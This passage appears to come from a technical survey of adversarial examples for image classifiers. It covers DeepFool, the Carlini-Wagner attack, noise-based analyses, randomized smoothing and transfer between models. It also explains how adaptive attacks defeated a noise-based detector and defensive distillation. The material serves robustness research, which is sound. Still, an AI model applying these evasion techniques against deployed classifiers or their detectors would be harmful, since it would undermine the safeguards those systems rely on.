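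In 2014, robustness seemed to come with slightly better accuracy, as the error rate on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits in a test set of 10,000. The 17.9% error rate on adversarial examples was for the same one-step attack used in training, and a stronger search could have found more errors. When the network misclassified one of these examples, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The loss of clean accuracy became clear only later, when researchers trained larger networks against stronger attacks.

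Adversarial examples made on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while transfer in the other direction succeeded 40.9% of the time.

### The boundary tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the clean score $w^\top x$ grows with the number of inputs, as the change in the score does. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the score and the change stays constant.

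They checked this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both had a test error of 2.7%. Making each one misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. These are root mean square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the extra dimensions made almost no difference.

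They also built a linear classification problem without close adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. It gave the noisy half weights near zero and the other half equal weights. The shortest route to the boundary turns the right half mid-grey, which a person would also place between the classes, and going further produces a genuine member of the other class. Although this classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, an attacker must change half of them by 0.5 each to reach the boundary.

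In their own account, closeness depends on the angle at which the boundary passes through the data. Real images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within the sheet while leaning over so far that it runs close to the sheet outside it. Tanay and Griffin measured the lean against the nearest centroid classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them. If the boundary passes through the midpoint and leans by an angle $\delta$, its distance from either class average is

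$$d = r \cos\delta,$$

where $r$ is half the distance between the two averages. As $\delta$ approaches 90 degrees, $d$ approaches zero.

Tilting the boundary a long way can barely reduce accuracy if the tilt is towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin worked through an example with normally distributed data whose variance was 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2% of the answers. By the formula above, the same tilt can bring the boundary more than six times closer to the class averages.

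They then looked for tilting in support vector machines trained on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularization, which limits how closely a classifier fits individual training images. With the strongest regularization, the boundary was tilted about 4 degrees from that of the nearest centroid classifier, and with weak regularization about 83 degrees. The test error was lowest in between. With weak regularization, the classifier had begun to overfit by tilting towards directions of low variance, and the perturbations that fooled it looked like fine random noise, much like those for deep networks on photographs. With stronger regularization, they looked more like a blurry average 3 minus an average 7.

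Regularization worked only when it applied to the pixel values. After a standard preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales every direction of variation to the same size, a regularized linear classifier had a test error of 1.5% but adversarial examples at a distance of around $10^{-18}$. The tiny distance is partly an artefact, because numerical error had left slight variance in directions that should have had none, but the example still shows that a classifier can have good test accuracy with almost no margin.

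These results refute the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause close adversarial examples. In the formula for $\epsilon_{\min}$, enlarging an image by interpolation raises the score and the sum of the weights in the same proportion, so the distance stays the same. In the black-and-white problem, all the weight is on pixels that differ by a full 1 between the classes, which makes the score as large as it can be for those weights. Adversarial examples are close to clean inputs when a classifier puts much of its weight on inputs that differ little between classes. Linearity allows an attacker to add up the effects of small changes to those inputs, but it doesn't explain why training puts the weight there.

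The claim that deep networks are close to linear around an image has held up better. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner followed straight lines from the first 1,000 MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to their adversarial examples. The score of the chosen wrong class rose almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. Tanay and Griffin's account doesn't conflict with this, since a tilted boundary can be flat. They also suggested that deep networks have close adversarial examples because overfitting tilts their boundaries, but they had not tested this on a deep network. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended their hypothesis with a conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt.

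### DeepFool

A nearly linear network should also make it easy to find the nearest adversarial example, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, showed. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest L2 perturbation goes straight to the boundary, at a right angle to it:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

DeepFool treats a deep network as linear around the current image, takes this step, and repeats the calculation at the new point:

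1. For each wrong class, compute how far its score is behind that of the current class, and the gradient of that difference.
2. Divide the difference by the length of its gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class. If the difference is 4 and the gradient has length 8, the estimate is 0.5.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat until the network's answer changes, then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

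The search usually took fewer than three steps, which is further evidence that networks are close to linear over these distances. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of its image and reported the average ratio over the test set.

| Network | Data set | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
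| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | | 0.047 |

DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than L-BFGS did and was much faster, taking 1.1 seconds instead of more than 50 on the Network in Network model. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation about one five-hundredth as long as the image was enough to change the classification.

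DeepFool's comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. That method changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the L-infinity norm but makes the L2 norm larger than necessary. The comparison also used one $\epsilon$ for a whole data set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so most images were changed more than they needed to be. In the L-infinity norm, DeepFool's advantage on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks fell to a factor of about two or three.

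The size of the perturbation also mattered for adversarial training, and by 2015 some experiments had already shown lower accuracy on clean images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their four smaller networks for five more passes over the data, using only perturbed images. With DeepFool's perturbations, the clean test error fell in every case, for example from 22.6% to 20.0% for LeNet on CIFAR-10. With fast gradient sign perturbations, it rose in every case, including from 1% to 4.4% for LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5% to 21.2% for the Network in Network model. They suggested that the larger perturbations had changed some images so much that their original labels were no longer right. Goodfellow's group had also trained on clean images, which may be why they saw no such loss.

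### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the original approach of minimizing distance and misclassification together, and looked for a better way to write the problem. For a chosen wrong class $t$, their L2 attack solves

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The second term measures how far class $t$ is behind the leading class, and becomes zero as soon as $t$ catches up. From then on, the optimizer works only on making the perturbation shorter.

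Using scores instead of the cross-entropy loss made it easier to balance reaching the target class against keeping the perturbation small. When a network is confident, the probability of a wrong class hardly changes with small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of the loss was about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to move the search away from the clean image was therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where the loss for class $t$ outweighed the distance term. On MNIST, replacing the loss with the score difference shortened the average perturbation for a random target class by about a fifth.

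They kept pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which stays in that range for any $w_i$. They found the smallest successful $c$ by binary search. They then rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file. When rounding undid the attack, they repaired the result, which had seldom been necessary with earlier, larger perturbations.

The table compares the average L2 distances. The nearest wrong class is the fairest comparison with DeepFool, which is untargeted.

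| Data set | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, nearest class | Carlini-Wagner, random class | Carlini-Wagner, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The attack succeeded on every image. The CIFAR-10 average of 0.17 is somewhat too low, because the network misclassified about a fifth of the clean images and each of those counted as a distance of zero. Without them, the average would be about 0.21. The ImageNet test used only images that the network had classified correctly. Changing its answer to a random class took a root mean square change of about 0.0019 per value, or half a grey level, compared with 0.0065 for AlexNet in 2013. The comparison is rough because the networks and image sizes differ.

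In the L-infinity norm, the improvement was smaller. The average distance to the nearest wrong class was 0.13 on MNIST, 0.0092 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on ImageNet. Repeated gradient sign steps gave 0.14, 0.0078 and 0.004, so they did slightly better on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet distance is one grey level, the smallest change an image file can store. A single gradient sign step also reached some wrong class at that distance, but it produced a randomly chosen wrong class on only 2% of images, while repeated steps did so on 99%. Even if a network is nearly linear along the right path, the gradient at the clean image does not reliably point toward a particular distant class.

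A better search could also overturn a claim of robustness. Defensive distillation, then a popular defence, trains a second network to reproduce the first network's probabilities, with the scores divided by a large number, typically 100. It had reduced the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it also made the network's scores about 100 times larger, so the gradient of the loss rounded to zero and the older attacks failed. Their attack fooled the distilled networks on every image. Distillation raised the average L2 distance to a random class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so it had moved the boundary a little, but far less than the failed attacks had suggested.

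### Minimal distances in 2026

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because it reruns the whole search for every value of $c$. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) proposed a faster attack and compared it with several other successors, including Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN). *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, and DDN ranked first for L2 distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

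No single attack finds the shortest perturbation for every image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore ran a pool of minimum-distance attacks and kept the shortest perturbation found for each image. They used these distances to plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. The area under the complete curve equals the mean distance, the older summary figure, if clean images that the model misclassifies count as zero. The curve also shows how the distances are spread.

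They tested combinations of attacks on 13 models built to resist adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared them with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, which most researchers run at one fixed budget. In the L2 norm, their combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best result of the whole pool on 12 of the 13 models. It used 4,000 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In the L-infinity norm, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. The distances these attacks find are all upper bounds on the size of the shortest adversarial perturbation.

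Scionis and colleagues also found that the choice of budget largely determines which models look most robust. When they changed it from the value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the L-infinity ranking.

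## 2015 to 2019: random noise compared with adversarial perturbations

Experiments in 2013 had shown that networks withstand far more random noise than adversarial perturbation, but did not quantify the difference. In 2016 theorists found a rule relating the amount of noise a clean image can withstand to its distance from the decision boundary. A separate question is whether adversarial examples stay misclassified after noise is added. If they usually don't, a defender could use noise to detect them, or even to recover the correct classification.

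### Random directions and the square root of the dimension

If the decision boundary is flat, a step of length $t$ at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route brings the image $t\cos\theta$ closer to the boundary. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, and $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A random perturbation must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest one to reach the boundary. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

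Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to an attacker who can choose the worst direction, but only among combinations of $m$ random patterns. These combinations form a random $m$-dimensional subspace $S$. The part of the shortest route that lies within $S$ has about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its full length, so the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace has length

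$$\|r_S\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r\|.$$

When $m = 1$, the perturbation is random noise, and when $m = d$, it is an unrestricted attack. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one that works, and people may still not notice it in a photograph.

For a flat boundary, the rule holds with high probability up to constant factors. When $m$ is at least 250, the bounds that Fawzi and colleagues plotted put the true length between about 0.90 and 1.13 times the estimate. The bounds are much looser for a single random direction, because it may run almost parallel to the boundary. With two classes and many dimensions, half of all random directions need a perturbation more than $1.48\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest.

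If the boundary is curved, it may bend away from a random path, or towards it, long before the path would have reached a flat one. Fawzi and colleagues therefore needed a limit on curvature. At each point of the boundary, they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays on one side of it. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so it is zero for a flat boundary and $1/R$ for a sphere of radius $R$. The square-root rule holds, with somewhat wider constants, if

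$$\kappa\,\|r\| \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is close to 1 when $m$ is large. For $m = d/100$, this means that the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times the length of the shortest perturbation. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby wrong class, so the sharp corners where two such boundaries meet don't violate it.

To check the rule, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbations on 1,000 images for each of four networks, both in the full input space and within a random subspace. At $m = d/100$, the perturbations within the subspace were on average 1.04 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. The ratio varied most on MNIST, where such a subspace has only about eight dimensions. They reported no averages for $m$ below $d/100$, so the averages don't cover a single random direction. They also drew two-dimensional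 slices through the decision boundaries, which looked nearly flat except at the corners. The slices support the curvature condition but don't prove it, because a boundary can bend in directions outside them.

Another test used a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding a faint combination of these words to a photograph changed a network's classification, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

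### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same flat boundary to turn an error rate in noise into a distance. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Its component along any fixed direction, including the shortest route to the boundary, is then also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the boundary is at distance $D$, a noisy copy of the image crosses it with probability $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

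$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. With only three input values, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary. The distance of 0.23 does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does, so in many dimensions a small error rate under large noise implies an adversarial perturbation much smaller than the noise.

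Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues departed from the line most, with errors further away than predicted. These distances are upper bounds, because PGD may miss the nearest error.

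The formula can also be applied to one wrong class at a time. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph, with noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, as "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and PGD found an image classified as "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached a different class, "indri", at 0.024, so the error rate for one class can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

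Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to clean images as we should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy images. This links the two weaknesses but doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can still recognize.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The formula for $D$ assumes a flat boundary. A related result holds for any classifier, although it concerns the noisy copies instead of the clean image. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose that a noisy copy falls in $E$ with probability $\mu$, which is less than one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that

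$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to } E \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The two sides are equal when $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The ordinary isoperimetric inequality states that, of all flat shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest perimeter. For Gaussian noise, half-spaces take the place of circles: of all sets with probability $\mu$, a half-space gains the least probability when every point within a distance $\epsilon$ is added to it. For any error set, therefore,

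$$P(\text{a noisy copy is within } \epsilon \text{ of } E) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half at $\epsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which gives the bound on the median.

At $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this limit only to 0.48. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five models by running PGD on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that all five were close to the limit. A model near the limit can become more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Adversarial training had reduced these errors, raising the noise level at which the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 1% of noisy copies.

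The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, because the clean image is at the centre of the noise, where almost none of the noisy copies fall. A classifier could therefore be safe near the clean image and still do badly further out. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small changes to each pixel, but at $\sigma = 0.3$ it classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which is far from linear behaviour. Separate work proved impossibility results for other input distributions.

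### Training on random noise

The square-root rule also explains why training on random noise protected so little against adversarial examples in 2014. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with two controls. One randomly added or subtracted the full budget of 0.25 at each pixel, and the other drew each pixel's change uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. The resulting networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained only on clean ones.

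In the earlier example of a linear score with 784 weights of size 0.05, the gradient sign perturbation changed the score by 9.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the score changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $0.25 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 0.35. Training on this noise therefore almost never exposes the network to changes as harmful as the attack.

Training on much larger noise does help. Ford and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, which moved the nearest errors further from clean images, though less than adversarial training did. It also lowered clean accuracy slightly. An Inception v3 network for ImageNet fell from 75.9% to 74.2% with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, and to 72.4% with $\sigma$ up to 0.8. The training didn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified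 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Noise can also help expose false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only made gradients vanish, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test takes much less computation than a strong attack and needs no gradient. The MNIST network would have failed it despite being robust to small changes, so failing the test suggests but does not prove that a claim of robustness is false.

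### Adding noise to an adversarial example

The flat boundary also gives a prediction for adversarial examples. If an adversarial example lies at a depth $h$ beyond the boundary, noise carries it back with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{h}{\sigma}\right).$$

An example exactly on the boundary returns to the correct side half the time. An example one standard deviation past the boundary returns 15.9% of the time, and one two standard deviations past it returns 2.3% of the time. The probability never exceeds one half, however strong the noise, because a flat boundary leaves at least as much space around the example on the wrong side as on the correct side.

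This makes even adversarial examples just past the decision boundary look stable when the noise is only as long as the perturbation. Noise of length $\|r\|$ has a standard deviation of $\|r\|/\sqrt{d}$ in any one direction. An ImageNet example that crosses the boundary by 0.5% of $\|r\|$ is about two standard deviations past it, so it stays misclassified about 97.7% of the time. The 2% that DeepFool adds to each perturbation is nearly eight standard deviations.

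Tabacof and Valle (2015) ran this kind of test in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* before the theory was available. They used L-BFGS to make 125 adversarial examples for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the OverFeat network on ImageNet. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial example and its original, 100 times at each strength, with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the perturbation. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation, especially on ImageNet, to move the adversarial examples completely out of the wrong class, and the clean images were even more stable.

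Tabacof and Valle took this as evidence that adversarial examples occupy fairly dense regions and are not isolated points. The result does rule out isolated points, but it doesn't show that the regions are deep, since an example barely past a flat boundary would also survive noise of that length. A flat boundary also fits the difference between their ImageNet and MNIST results. On ImageNet, usually either nearly all the noisy copies of an image kept the same class or nearly all of them changed, while intermediate results were more common on MNIST. When the noise is as long as the perturbation, two standard deviations of the noise in the direction across the boundary equal about 0.5% of the perturbation's length on ImageNet but 7% on MNIST, so the range of depths that gives intermediate results is narrower on ImageNet.

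They also found that, on ImageNet, noise with occasional large values changed more answers than Gaussian noise of the same variance. This result fits less well with a flat boundary and weights spread over many pixels. Under those conditions, the two kinds of noise should have almost the same effect, because a sum of many independent changes is nearly normal whatever the distribution of each one.

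### Compression, blur and photographs

Real images undergo changes that are not independent noise. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples for an Inception v3 network survived these changes. They took the images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, and measured the share that it classified correctly again after the change, called the destruction rate.

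"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that repeat small gradient sign steps, one moving away from the correct class and the other toward the class the network considered least likely. With each pixel changed by at most 16 grey levels, changes of brightness and contrast restored the correct classification for under 5% of the images from the first two attacks and under 20% from the least-likely-class attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored more, up to 80% to 90% for the attacks with repeated steps, but none of them restored every image.

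In the best-known test, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and gave the cropped photos to the network. They used 102 images for each setting. In one version they chose the images at random, and in the other they kept only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. The table shows the destruction rates.

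| Attack | 16 grey levels, random | 16 grey levels, confident | 4 grey levels, random | 4 grey levels, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 12.5% | 5.1% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Repeated steps | 40.4% | 60.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Repeated steps, least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |

Most of the fast gradient sign examples at 16 grey levels were still misclassified after being photographed, although the attack wasn't designed for that. These perturbations go well past the boundary, which on Inception v3 is about one grey level away in the L-infinity norm. But distance past the boundary, as measured by confidence, doesn't explain the other two rows. With repeated steps, photographing the examples removed a larger share of the confident errors than of the errors on randomly chosen images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that repeated steps reach high confidence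 through subtle combinations of pixel changes, which a photograph disrupts. The samples are small, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the increase from 40.4% to 60.0% is hard to attribute to chance alone.

### A detector that used noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tried to detect adversarial examples by how their class scores changed under noise. Their detector works as follows:

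1. Record the class that the network chooses for the input.
2. Add random noise many times and measure how much each other class gains on the chosen one, on average.
3. Compare each gain with the gains that clean images of the chosen class usually show.
4. If some class gains far more than usual, flag the input as adversarial and take that class as the probable true answer.

With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of about 1%, the detector flagged 99.1% of PGD examples for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.6% for five ImageNet networks. Adding a classifier trained on the same measurements to recover the right class gave the CIFAR-10 network an accuracy of 92.7% on attacked images and 96.0% on clean ones.

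The adversarial examples were farther from the boundary than clean images, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so noise should have disturbed the clean images more if the boundary were flat. Roth and colleagues found that the adversarial examples were instead in cone-shaped regions surrounded by the correct class, so random sideways steps tended to raise that class's score. In their tests, noise alone generally did not restore the right answer, because the average probability of the correct class rose but did not become the highest.

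Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies. The detection rate on the wide network fell to 71.4%, with false alarms on 4.5% of clean images. They considered this detection rate remarkably high, but a better attack soon lowered it much further.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, recorded the average scores of ordinary images in each class, with and without noise. They used PGD to make adversarial examples whose scores matched both averages for the wrong class. The budget was still 8/255, and the attack fooled the classifier on more than 99% of images. They tested Roth's detector and a stronger one, a small network trained on the same scores. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that each detector flagged when it was set to flag 5% of clean images. The noise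 had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Roth's test | Small network as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 100% |
| PGD averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| PGD matching the scores of ordinary images | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged the matched examples less often than they flagged clean images. Training a new detector on these examples raised detection to 62.7%, but an attack aimed at that detector reduced it to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%.

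The matched examples were almost as stable under noise as clean images. For the ordinary examples, Hosseini and colleagues found a range of noise levels in which the correct class became the most likely one on average. This could not happen with a single flat boundary, because the wrong class would always keep at least half of the noisy copies. The region around an adversarial example can therefore be narrow or broad, depending on how the attacker searched for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) makes the same criticism of Roth's detector, arguing that the peculiarities of standard attacks cannot be used to identify every adversarial example.

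### Randomized smoothing

Noise has been more useful as part of the classifier, in a method called randomized smoothing. A base classifier $f$ labels many noisy copies of an image, and the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. To fool $g$, an attacker has to change the majority vote, which is harder than finding one nearby image that $f$ gets wrong. Earlier papers had proved guarantees for this method, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that can be derived from the vote shares alone.

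Suppose that $f$ gives the leading class to a share $p_A$ of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.90$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.64)$, or 0.73.

With two classes the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the proof again leads to a flat boundary. An attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, which shifts all the noisy copies with it. Nothing is known about $f$ except its vote share around the original image, so the proof looks for the classifier with that share that loses the most votes after the shift. This worst classifier puts all its errors beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. After the shift, the correct class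 keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is more than half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same vote share keeps at least as many votes. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the network's real boundary, and it cannot be improved without further information about $f$.

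Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from random samples and used a conservative lower bound for $p_A$. The certificate therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. Large radii need many samples. If the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies of an input to the same class, the vote share is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of $2.46\sigma$ in the two-class formula. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies $3.81\sigma$, a radius just over 50% larger from 100 times as many copies.

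More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues reported the following results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the L2 radius in that row.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
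|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Raising the noise level $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered clean accuracy by 23 percentage points. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on an image of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of about 194, while the certified perturbations have lengths of 1 or 2. Larger images remain recognizable with more noise per pixel, so the method can use a higher $\sigma$ at higher resolution.

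These radii are small compared with the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, which allows each value to change by four grey levels. If every value of an ImageNet image changes by the same amount, an L2 length of 0.5 allows only about a third of a grey level per value, and a length of 3.0 allows about two. But a certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented.

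*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described randomized smoothing as the state-of-the-art way to certify images in the L2 norm. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is that a base classifier must be trained from scratch to recognize noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids this training by removing much of the noise from each noisy copy of an image before an existing classifier labels it.

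## 2016 to 2019: transfer between models measured and explained

Until 2016, the evidence that adversarial examples transfer came from a few small models, nearly all trained on handwritten digits. Transfer mattered in practice because companies were offering classifiers that let customers send an input and receive a label, but not see the parameters or the gradient. If examples made on one model usually fool others trained for the same task, keeping the parameters secret gives little protection.

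### Transfer between kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. A nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the training images closest to the input and copies their label. They first measured transfer within each kind of classifier. They split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000, trained one model of each kind on each set, and tested every model on the adversarial examples made for the other four of its kind. The logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of each other's examples, and the networks at least 49%. The other three kinds were more robust.

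They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and tested transfer between kinds. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The network was the hardest target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source model, and the decision tree was the easiest, with rates from 47.20% to 89.29%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

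In this experiment, Papernot and colleagues matched the total size of the perturbations for four of the source models, but their attack on the decision tree produced changes less than a tenth as large. That difference alone may explain why examples made on the tree transferred badly.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) later found a reason trees are so easy to attack. A decision tree runs a series of threshold tests on single pixels, and a threshold can be very close to pure black or pure white. In a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, one test separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002. An attack aimed at another model had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that shifts nearly every pixel a little will cross some such threshold on almost every path through the tree. When Demontis and colleagues attacked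 Android malware detectors and allowed only a few features to change, the forests were much more robust.

### Any wrong class or a chosen one

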